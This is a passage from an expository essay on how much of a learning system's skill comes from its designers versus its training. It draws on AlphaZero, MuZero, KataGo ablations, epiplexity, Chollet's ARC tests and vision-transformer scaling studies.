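We could try to divide the best program's 3,000 points between search and learning. If its designers add search first, the rating rises from 0 to 1,000, so search gets 1,000 points and learning gets the other 2,000. If they add learning first, search gets 2,000, even though the final program is the same.

Removing parts doesn't show how to divide competence between them either. The finished program loses 2,000 points without search and 2,000 without learning. These losses add up to 4,000 points, more than the program could lose in total, so they can't be shares of its competence.

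The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed what is now a standard way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. It averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could join. Search contributes 1,000 in one order and 2,000 in the other, so its Shapley value is 1,500. Learning also gets 1,500, for a total of 3,000. This convention is fair because it treats the two parts alike and divides the whole total. But the result depends on at least two choices that the program doesn't determine.

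The shares depend partly on the baseline. A program "without search" might choose moves at random, use its network's first guess, or look a single move ahead. Suppose it looks one move ahead, and this gives it a rating of 600 without learning and 2,000 with it. Full search then adds 400 points if it is added before learning and 1,000 if it is added after, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 700. Learning gets 1,700. Search's share has fallen from half to 29%, although the finished program still has a rating of 3,000.

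The shares also depend on how finely we divide the program. Suppose we count search as two parts, a simulator that knows the rules and a procedure for deciding which lines to simulate, and that neither is any use without the other. The three parts can now be added in six orders. Averaged over these, learning gets about 1,333 points and the two halves of search get about 833 each, or 1,667 together. So search gains 167 points just because we described it in more detail. An author who lists a system's built-in parts one by one, as Marcus does, could therefore raise the designers' total without finding anything new.

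It is unclear what learning without search would mean for AlphaZero. Experimenters could switch off the search when the trained network plays, but the network would still have learned from moves that the search chose. They could instead train a new network without search, but it would learn something different.

Differences between ratings are still well defined. Replacing a particular program's search with a particular alternative weakens it by a definite amount, and researchers have measured many such differences in real game-playing programs. But they can't add these amounts up and treat them as shares of competence.

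### The information in AlphaZero's weights

We could count bits of information instead of rating points, and ask how many came from the designers and how many from experience. AlphaZero is an awkward case because its experience came from games it generated itself.

Claude Shannon's information theory has a result called the data processing inequality:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

The mutual information I measures how much information one thing contains about another. If X is data about an unknown W, and we compute Y from X alone, then Y can't contain more information about W than X does. For instance, sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate can make the plate easier to read but can't add information about the number.

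There is a similar result for Kolmogorov complexity (K), or shortest-program length:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

For AlphaZero, x is the rules of chess together with the seed for the random numbers, f is the training program, and f(x) is the trained network. The constant c depends only on the programming language. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, estimate that the rules fit in a few hundred bytes and note that the training algorithm is also short. The network has tens of millions of weights. At four bytes each, 20 million weights would take up 80 megabytes, yet the inequality implies that a far shorter file could reproduce all of them. The file would contain the rules, the code and the seed, and opening it would mean running the whole of AlphaZero's training again. (A real run on thousands of chips also has random differences in timing, which would take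 more bits to record, but those bits would have nothing to do with chess.)

By this count, training added almost nothing, and nearly all the information in AlphaZero came from its designers and the people who invented chess. But the same reasoning leads to implausible conclusions. A mathematician who proves a theorem would add nothing, because the theorem already follows from the axioms, and someone who had just read the rules of chess would have as much information about the game as the world champion. A program that plays perfect chess can also be very short, since it only has to follow every line to the end and pick the best move, but it would take impossibly long to run.

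### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues attribute the puzzle to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. They propose a measure, epiplexity, of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

To define it, take some data X and a limit T on running time. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data within that limit. Each program has a cost with two parts: its own length, |P|, and the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help, E[log₂ 1/P(X)]. Let P* be the program with the lowest total cost. Then

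- the epiplexity of the data is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of that program;
- the time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that still looks random to the observer.

A million flips of a fair coin have a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives each side a probability of one half. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. The output of a good pseudorandom generator comes from a short program, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But an observer who can't crack the generator in the time available can predict its output no better than coin flips, so for that observer the output is nearly all entropy.

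Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method counts how many more bits the network needed to encode each batch of data before training on it than the finished network needs, then adds up the differences. If five equal batches needed 10, 7, 5, 4 and 4 bits at first, and the finished network needs 4 bits for each, the estimate is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. Their more rigorous method, in which one network learns from another, usually gives estimates several times smaller, though the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

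The researchers tested the idea on cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell gets a new value that depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. The researchers showed language models a starting row and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later.

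| Rule | What the automaton does | How training went | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Moves the pattern sideways, swapping zeros and ones at each step | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | Scrambles the row | Made no progress | Very high | Almost none |
| 54 | Forms patterns that travel and collide | Kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short and took the same number of steps to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. The length of a generating program can therefore be a poor guide to how much a learner gets out of its output.

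Another experiment with rule 54 is closer to the problem of perfect chess. It compared models that went straight to the final row with models that wrote out intermediate rows first. As computing power increased, the direct models learned more about the travelling patterns, and the estimated epiplexity rose. Past a certain point, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, probably because they now had enough computing power to apply the rule step by step. That solution is much simpler, so the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply.

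Finzi and colleagues give the same explanation for AlphaZero. With unlimited computing, the best player is a short program that examines every line. No real player can do this, so a strong one needs to know a great deal about which positions are good, and AlphaZero's training produced that knowledge by computation. I think this convincingly explains why tens of millions of weights are useful when the rules are so short. It is an argument from analogy, though, since their own chess measurements used games that people played on Lichess.

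Those measurements also show how much a designer can affect learning without adding any information in Shannon's sense. The researchers wrote out each chess game in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but the reverse is hard. Models that saw the position first made worse predictions but had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, they solved chess puzzles about as well as the other models and were clearly better at judging who was ahead.

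Epiplexity doesn't give us the shares, however. The estimates leave out the information needed to describe the architecture, the initial weights and the training algorithm, on the grounds that the amount is small and constant, but much of the designers' contribution is in those items. The researchers also emphasise that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

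Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, considers a simulator that generates price histories for training a model of financial risk. A learner that sees only the prices has a lot to discover, but the epiplexity can collapse if the learner also has the simulator's code. AlphaZero was given its simulator and still had a lot to learn, because it couldn't play out every possible game of chess. So the epiplexity collapses only if the learner has both the code and enough computing power to use it.

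### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires skill, given what it started with and what it experienced, rather than dividing its skill into shares. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his tests, explains that developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, which hides how well the system itself generalises.

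For a single task, the core of Chollet's formula is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is high if a system will face situations very different from those it learned from. Priors are the part of a solution already present in the system's starting state, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. The full formula also gives weight to skill level and averages over many tasks. AlphaZero would score badly because it had a perfect simulator of each game and needed millions of games to master it. A person who learned to play Go decently in a few hundred games would score much better on that task.

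Chollet's formula puts the designers' contribution in the denominator, as it should if we want to judge the learner. But he defined the terms using the lengths of shortest programs, which no one can compute in general. These definitions also bring back the puzzle about AlphaZero. Given the rules and a tree search, a few more lines of code are enough to specify perfect play. Taken literally, the definition would count almost the whole solution as priors, and the network's learning would hardly matter.

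Chollet tried to hold priors fixed instead of measuring them. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are supposed to require only basic ideas about things like objects, numbers and shapes, close to the core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants. If all test-takers have the same priors, differences in score should reflect something else.

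According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), systems beat the first version of ARC by using more computing power, and ARC-AGI-2 was a response to them. The best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.0%, and ARC Prize put its cost at $0.20 per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the results, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. This supports Chollet's complaint that a score alone leaves out a lot. But we can infer little from cost per task about how much designers built into a system or how much data it had already seen.

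Chollet (2026) then introduced ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models. These results are old for this field, and ARC Prize has since tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra.

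The GPT-6 Astra test shows how hard it is to hold a system's starting point fixed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the model ran inside a standard harness, the software around the model, which let it carry forward notes it had chosen to keep. Giving every model the same harness makes comparisons fairer. But someone designed that memory, so a score achieved with it reflects the model and the harness together.

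Critics also doubt that the tests measure intelligence as Chollet defined it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that they may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) supports the definition but questions whether it covers everything people mean by intelligence. The requirement that a system's developers not have anticipated the tasks is also hard to meet, because developers anticipate a test once it is famous, and keeping the exact puzzles secret only partly solves the problem.

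I think Chollet's proposal has worked better as a reason to keep making new tests than as a way of calculating anything. It also addresses a slightly different question from ours, since a high score would show that a system learns efficiently from its starting point, but not who deserves credit for making it a good learner.

### Three questions to ask instead

"How much came from the designers?" runs together three questions that have separate answers:

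- What made the difference? This asks how the system's performance would change if someone replaced one part with a stated alternative.
- Where did the information lie? This asks how long a description of each part would have to be, for an observer with a stated amount of computing power.
- Who chose the content? This asks whether anyone knew what a part contained and decided that it should be there.

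The answers for AlphaZero's chess program come apart:

| Part | What made the difference? | Where did the information lie? | Who chose the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of chess | With other rules it would have learned another game | A few hundred bytes | Generations of chess players; DeepMind chose to use them |
| Reward for winning | With the opposite reward it would have learned to lose | A few bits | The designers |
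| Initial random weights | Another random draw would probably have given similar strength | Tens of millions of numbers, or one short seed | Nobody |
| Trained weights | Without them the search would have had only random guesses to guide it | Tens of millions of numbers, unless the observer can afford to repeat the training | Nobody, in any detail |

The reward is the clearest example of why the questions need separate answers. It takes only a few bits to describe, yet reversing it would have changed almost everything the network learned. The designers chose it knowing exactly what it rewarded. It also helped produce AlphaZero's opening moves, which they did not choose.

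Choosing the content is also a matter of degree. DeepMind's team tuned the search settings by keeping whatever won more games, so they could choose settings without knowing why they worked. A designer who trains several networks and releases the one whose play looks best has some influence over what it learned, even if they can't describe it.

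## What happens when supplied parts are removed from game players

Researchers can measure what one part of a game player contributes by removing or replacing it, in an experiment called an ablation. DeepMind and others have run ablations, or something close to them, on most of the parts that AlphaZero's designers supplied. It matters a great deal whether they removed the part only during play or also during learning.

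### Search in play and search in training

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's bare network in the same tournament as the full program. The bare network played whichever move it gave the highest probability, without looking ahead. It was rated 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. With a gap that large, the bare network would be expected to win about one game in 200,000.

Search added 2,130 points to the program's rating, but the network was strong without it. The bare network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using its own search and 176 graphics chips. The network had also learned its moves from the search, so the 2,130 points measure only what search adds to a network already trained with it.

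Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a similar comparison in chess. They rated AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it, playing in three ways:

| Program | Plays the move its network rates highest | Plays by its network's value estimates alone | Searches with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
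| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero if the alternative was the network's favourite move, but only 478 if the alternative was its value estimates. Leela's network without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with it, so better training can make up for a lot of missing search. (These ratings are not comparable with the Go ratings, because they come from a different game and a different set of players.)

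Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own chess player, which does not search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluate every legal move in every position, which produced 15 billion evaluations. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict these evaluations. The program plays the move with the best predicted evaluation. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. It also solved 95% of 10,000 puzzles. Barely 1% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so memorisation can't explain that score.

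The play of a transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations is good evidence that a network can play strong chess without search. But Stockfish searched for a twentieth of a second to produce each training example, and the evaluations took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. Stockfish's evaluation network had learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human chess heuristics, so human knowledge reached the transformer indirectly, although nobody programmed any strategy into it.

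The program also got help from Stockfish during its games on Lichess. When it gave each of its five best moves a winning chance above 99%, it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game, so the researchers had Stockfish check these positions and pick the move.

### Layers and symmetry

AlphaGo Zero's designers trained four networks on the same games to measure the gains from two improvements: residual layers and a single network for both moves and values. Each added about 600 Elo points. The games came from AlphaGo Zero after 72 hours of training, and it already had both improvements, so even the worst of the four networks learned from games by a program with the best design. In ordinary self-play, a worse network would have produced worse games and then learned from them, so the two improvements may matter more than these figures suggest.

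The joint network's gain came partly from speed. Each program had five seconds per move, and a program that predicts both the move and the winner with one network can examine more positions in that time. The joint network was slightly worse at predicting human professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win.

All four networks were convolutional, so the comparison can't show whether convolution was necessary. Marcus wrote that he would be "astonished" if DeepMind could get equally good results in Go, with comparable training time, without convolution or something that served a similar purpose. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer that reads a position as a string of 77 characters. It has no built-in grid, so it had to learn which characters stand for neighbouring squares. It still learned to play well, though it needed a huge number of labelled examples.

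*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes a transformer designed for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions about the size of their own model play better and need less computation, and they credit this to adaptations for chess. So designers can remove convolution, but they have found it useful to replace it with other knowledge of the game. A transformer also applies the same weights to every square, which Marcus could reasonably say serves a similar purpose to convolution. His prediction has held so far, partly because he worded it so broadly.

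The evidence on symmetry is less direct. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero, which did not use the symmetry of the Go board, beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40, a lead of about 70 Elo points. If the programs had been equally strong, AlphaZero would have done at least this well about 3% of the time, so it was probably the better player.

But AlphaZero also learned from far more games, which may have replaced the extra examples that AlphaGo Zero's designers got by rotating and reflecting positions. Measuring how much symmetry helps would require training two programs with the same amount of computing, identical except that only one uses symmetry.

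### Learning a substitute for the rules

MuZero is the most impressive case of removing something that AlphaZero's designers had supplied. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced AlphaZero's built-in simulator with one that the program learns. MuZero has three learned functions:

- h turns the current position and recent history into a set of numbers called a hidden state;
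- g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state;
- f takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities p and a value v, like AlphaZero's network.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and g three times, then uses f to evaluate the result, all without having to work out what the board would look like.

MuZero learns all three functions together from games it has played. Training starts from a real position at time t and feeds g the next five moves of the game. At each step k, from 0 to 5, it compares the predictions with what happened:

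l = Σₖ [ lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The three terms in brackets penalise errors in predicting the moves that the search preferred (π), the result of the game (z) and the immediate reward (u). No term requires the hidden state to match the board. If two positions call for the same moves and lead to the same results, training does not require MuZero to distinguish them.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a network of 16 residual blocks instead of AlphaZero's 20. It also set a record across 57 Atari games, beating the previous best program on 42 of them. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but it still matched AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator, when both had ten seconds per move.

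The designers still gave MuZero a tree search, a convolutional network, a set of possible moves and a reward for winning. They also gave it the legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions it reached during search. It practised on software that enforced the rules, but it could not use that software to simulate moves during search. In this respect it was much like a child who learns chess by playing against someone who rejects illegal moves. MuZero's results are strong evidence that AlphaZero's built-in simulator was a convenience, at least for a program that can play millions of games.

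The learned substitute captures the rules only partly. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go, the board game Gomoku and three Atari games. They added a decoder that turned hidden states back into pictures of the game. In the board games, the pictures were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry after twenty. In the Atari games, they got much worse beyond the five steps used in training. The researchers concluded that MuZero still plays well because its search corrects many of the errors, although very large searches could make it play worse.

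The pictures were also less accurate for positions from early in training, which the finished program rarely reached. MuZero's substitute for the written rules of Go works best near positions it has practised, while the rules themselves work equally well even in positions no good player would allow. Its designers therefore lost some reliability in unfamiliar positions by leaving the rules out.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also removed search from training, but only for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. They trained a similar network by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action, and used no search in training or play. The network learned more slowly than MuZero, and its final score was much lower. The lack of search may have been the reason, but the learning rule changed as well.

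Another test kept MuZero's learning rule but varied the amount of search during training. MuZero learned to play effectively with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions, though it did much better with more. This result may not apply to Go, because a fully trained MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation per move and gained little from longer searches, whereas longer searches helped a lot in Go.

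### Putting Go knowledge back

KataGo's developer added improvements to AlphaZero's method, rather than removing parts, to see how much training they would save. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, after the equivalent of about 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics chip, compared with about 74 years for ELF. KataGo still started from random play and used no human games.

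Wu then trained versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out one improvement at a time. The last column shows how much training each version needed, compared with the full program, to reach the same strength.

| Improvement left out | Specific to Go? | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
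| Inputs describing ladders, liberties and safe areas, and two shortcuts for ending games | Yes | 1.55 times |
| Searching deeply on some moves and quickly on the rest | No | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the training targets | No | 1.25 times |

Multiplying the factors gives about a 3.6-fold saving for the general improvements, 2.6-fold for the Go-specific ones, and 9.1-fold for all six. This assumes that the improvements work independently, which Wu did not test. He suspects the total is too low, because several of the improvements were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. The rest of the fifty-fold saving must come from other differences between the programs.

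Predicting the final ownership of each point helps KataGo learn because the result of a game contains so little information. If KataGo loses after misjudging one corner, the result does not show which part of the board it got wrong, but the final ownership does. Wu thinks the same idea could work in other domains where an outcome is made up of smaller events that a program can also learn to predict, so even the Go-specific part of KataGo is partly an application of a general method.

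The ladder inputs are more clearly human knowledge, since a hand-written procedure gives KataGo information about ladders that AlphaGo Zero had to learn. Wu concluded that such features were far from obsolete, even though AlphaZero had succeeded without them.

These results complicate Sutton's claim that the gains from built-in knowledge level off. The ownership and score predictions were still helping at the end of the runs, when the programs played about as well as human professionals. But the runs lasted two days, which is a short time to test a claim about the long run, and a designer could make up for leaving out the Go features by using 1.55 times as much computing. The experiment measures how fast the programs learned, so it can't show whether the extra knowledge would have raised their final strength.

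### A blind spot that nobody designed

KataGo can beat any human professional, yet it has a weakness that amateurs can exploit. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found it by training an opponent specifically to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go poorly in general. Its best-known strategy is to get KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the group. Human players learned to use the same attack, which also worked on other Go programs.

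Convolution was one possible cause of the vulnerability to cyclic attacks. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, and it might fail to track a group that loops back on itself. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, but the new program was still vulnerable. They also trained KataGo against cyclic attacks. This helped against the attacks used in training, but newly trained opponents could still beat it, mostly with variations on the cyclic attack.

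So convolution does not fully explain the weakness. Self-play is a plausible cause, because two copies of a program with the same blind spot are unlikely to exploit it. Changing the network could not test this, since the transformer program's training also relied on self-play. Ablations that measure strength in Elo can miss such weaknesses, because a program's rating depends on the opponents it meets. KataGo's rating was superhuman before anyone trained an opponent to look for this flaw.

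### Learning from wins and losses alone

In Go and chess nobody knows the best move in most positions, so researchers can only compare programs with other players. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used two games that a computer can solve exactly, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

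The researchers trained their own version of AlphaZero, which learned only from its search and the results of its games. They also trained a version that got extra lessons during training from a solver, a program that works out the best moves. They then checked 60 complete games by each version for mistakes:

| Game | Games without a mistake, ordinary training | Games without a mistake, with solver's lessons | Best moves chosen, ordinary training | Best moves chosen, with solver's lessons |
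|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 61% | 95% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 47% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 79% | 85% |

Ordinary training did work on square Chomp boards, where the program found the winning moves in the games the researchers examined. The first player can win on those boards by taking the square diagonally next to the losing one, then copying the opponent's moves on the other side. Rectangular boards have no known winning strategy this simple.

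The same search and a similar network played Chomp far better with the solver's lessons, so the ordinary program's problem was probably what it learned from rather than its capacity. But the researchers added correct answers rather than comparing different rewards, and correct answers are a much larger contribution than, say, a reward for capturing pieces. Even with the lessons, the program did not fully master the game. It had a perfect record from the usual starting position on the 10×11 board, but from random positions on that board it chose a best move only 83% of the time.

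Perfect play is a demanding standard, and AlphaZero's designers never claimed to have reached it. But the study shows that a system rewarded for winning can't be relied on to learn from millions of games everything that the rules imply, even in a game much simpler than chess.

### Chess concepts that nobody supplied

AlphaZero did learn a great deal from that reward. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched its chess network for ideas that people use but its designers had not given it, such as king safety, mobility and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop).

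The researchers trained probes, simple formulas that predict a concept from the activity in one layer of the network. They could predict many concepts more accurately from the network's inner layers than from the board encoding it received as input, so the network must have partly computed those concepts itself. The researchers also tested versions saved during training to see when each concept appeared. Many emerged at about the same point, early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run followed a very similar course.

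Early in training, the network's value estimates mostly tracked material (which side had more and better pieces). King safety and mobility became important only later. Its openings resembled those in the history of human chess in some ways, but it did not go through the same stages.

These results are good evidence for the empiricist, because the concepts are specific to chess and developed during training. But the results don't show that the network uses the concepts to choose its moves. McGrath and colleagues say their probes measure correlation, not causation, and the probes usually recovered a concept only incompletely. The researchers also chose which concepts to look for, mostly from those that programmers had written into chess engines. A probe for king safety can't reveal an idea that no person has had, so the results look human partly because of the method. McGrath and colleagues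 also began searching for patterns without a list of human concepts.

### Marcus's predictions and a missing experiment

In 2018, Marcus predicted that DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it really took out the human knowledge it claimed to have removed, and he called this indisputable. AlphaZero without symmetry and MuZero without a simulator both count against his prediction, but they don't refute it completely because both programs kept the tree search that he considered most important.

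MuZero also counts against his guess that playing both Atari and board games would take more innate machinery. It adds some parts, such as a way to handle rewards during a game, but these are general, whereas the simulator that was removed was specific to each game.

Marcus was right that AlphaZero would need retraining for a board of a different size. The method can overcome this limit, since a single KataGo network plays on boards from 9×9 to 19×19. But Wu achieved this by training the network on many sizes and designing layers that adjust for the board's width.

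These studies did not test his guess that the Atari program would fail at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in 2019 that methods without a model to plan with were still far behind at chess and Go. This makes his guess more likely to be right, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from search.

A direct test would train AlphaGo Zero's network by self-play with no search at any stage, while keeping its size, input and computing budget the same. None of the experiments here does this. The Q-learning test came close but used Ms. Pac-Man instead of Go. RLGO, an early program that learned Go from self-play, reached only a weak amateur level, but it evaluated positions by adding up scores for small patterns of stones instead of using a deep network. The first AlphaGo improved its move network by self-play without tree search, but only after that network had learned from human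 games.

If a network trained entirely without search came close to the 3,055 Elo points that AlphaGo Zero's network reached when playing without search, search would seem mainly to help a program play better with what it has learned. If it stayed at a weak amateur level, much of what AlphaGo Zero's network learned about Go would also be due to the designers' search procedure.

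## Whether more data replaces built-in structure in vision and language

AlphaZero's designers could often make up for a missing part by generating more games. Photographs and sentences are harder to come by, and animals and children learn from far fewer of them than machines do. This makes vision and language better places to test the idea that built-in structure is only a substitute for data. The idea combines three claims:

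- without the structure, a learner with enough data can reach the same final skill;
- without the structure, it can learn just as fast;
- without the structure, it will generalise to new cases as people do.

Someone could accept the claim about final skill and still think that a child needs built-in structure to learn a language in a few years.

### What a convolution builds in

The simplest network for images is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit in a layer receives every number from the layer below and has a separate weight for each. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) explains that a convolution is a special case of such a layer, in which many weights are fixed at zero and the rest are copies of one another.

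Take an image with two rows of three pixels, numbered x₁ to x₆, and a two-by-two filter with weights f₁ to f₄. The filter fits in two places, so it gives two outputs:

y₁ = f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + f₃x₄ + f₄x₅

y₂ = f₁x₂ + f₂x₃ + f₃x₅ + f₄x₆

An MLP would need 12 weights to produce two outputs from six pixels, while the convolution needs four. The difference grows quickly with image size. A layer with one output for every pixel of a 64×64 greyscale image needs about 17 million weights in an MLP, but only nine in a convolution with a three-by-three filter.

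The zeros in a convolutional layer's weights build in locality, since each output depends only on a small patch of the image. The copied weights build in translation equivariance, so if a cat moves to the right, the network's response to it moves right too. An MLP has neither property, so shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would not affect how well it learns, but a convolutional network would do much worse.

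A vision transformer has an intermediate amount of built-in structure. It cuts the image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence, so any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, gave each patch a code for its position, but these codes start out with no information about which patches are neighbours.

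### When the less structured network wins

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers and convolutional networks on subsets of a Google collection of 303 million labelled photographs. A vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that needed about as much computing when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

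The trained transformers also learned some of the structure that a convolution builds in. Neighbouring patches ended up with similar position codes, and so did patches in the same row or column. Some parts of the early layers attended only to nearby patches. These learned patterns are good evidence that data can replace built-in structure.

Bachmann and colleagues tried the same thing with MLPs, which have even less built-in structure. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet is much harder.

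| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no extra data | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| Larger MLP, first trained on 12 million other images | 94.2 | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| Convolutional network, no extra data | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

The extra images made up for the missing structure on the two easier tests but not on ImageNet, although the ImageNet pictures were also shrunk for the MLPs. The comparison favors the MLP, since the convolutional network had no extra data. As computing increases, training data must also grow faster for MLPs than for language transformers. For a hundredfold increase in computing, Bachmann and colleagues' formula recommends about 20 times as many images and a network 5 times as large. The usual advice for language transformers is to increase both data and network size about tenfold.

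The MLPs also had help from their designers, who randomly flipped, cropped and blended the training images, a practice called data augmentation. Without it, an MLP that had seen 12 million images scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10, below the 75.4% of an MLP trained on CIFAR-10 alone with augmentation. Flipping a photograph of a cat and keeping the label "cat" teaches the network that mirror images show the same thing. Bachmann and colleagues call this an indirect inductive bias. It is a clear case of what Brooks complained about, because people took structure out of the architecture and put some of it back through the data.

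The transformer's victory in 2020 also depended on which convolutional network it was compared with. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, point out that many studies compared transformers with an old convolutional design. They trained a newer one on about 4 billion labelled images, and it reached 90.4% on ImageNet, about the same as vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computing. They think this supports Sutton's bitter lesson, because data and computing mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. But the result counts against his further claim that built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way, because convolution seems unnecessary but not harmful at this scale.

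By 2026, the transformer's disadvantage on small datasets had largely disappeared too. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet for a plain vision transformer, versus 83.8% for a modern convolutional network of about the same size. In 2020, transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images had been a few percentage points behind convolutional networks.

ImageNet had not grown in the meantime, so the improvement came from people finding better training methods and components. One component of ViT-5 encodes how far apart two patches are, which restores some spatial information. Wang and colleagues also kept the older position codes, because with relative positions alone the network could not distinguish an image from a version with its patches flipped. Plain vision transformers are now standard in large models that handle both images and text, such as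 Qwen3-VL. That may be partly for convenience, since the same components can process both.

### Chicks that have seen one object

Even 1.3 million photographs is far more than some animals need. Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a box where the only object was a shape on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first object they see and tend to stay near it. In the second week, Wood showed each chick its own object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on another. The chicks preferred their own object even when it was shown from 11 ranges of viewpoint they had never seen.

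In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a copy of the box in a video game engine and recorded what a chick might see as it moved. They trained networks on these images without labels, then fitted a simple formula to each network's output to tell the two objects apart. Convolutional networks trained with five methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

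The scores of networks with random weights show what the architecture provides on its own. An untrained network with 10 layers scored 60.1%, and one with 34 layers scored 76.1%. After training with the best method, the smaller network reached 88.9%, while the larger one gained only about four points. The smaller network finished ahead despite starting with less of the solution built in, so structure and learning did substitute for each other here.

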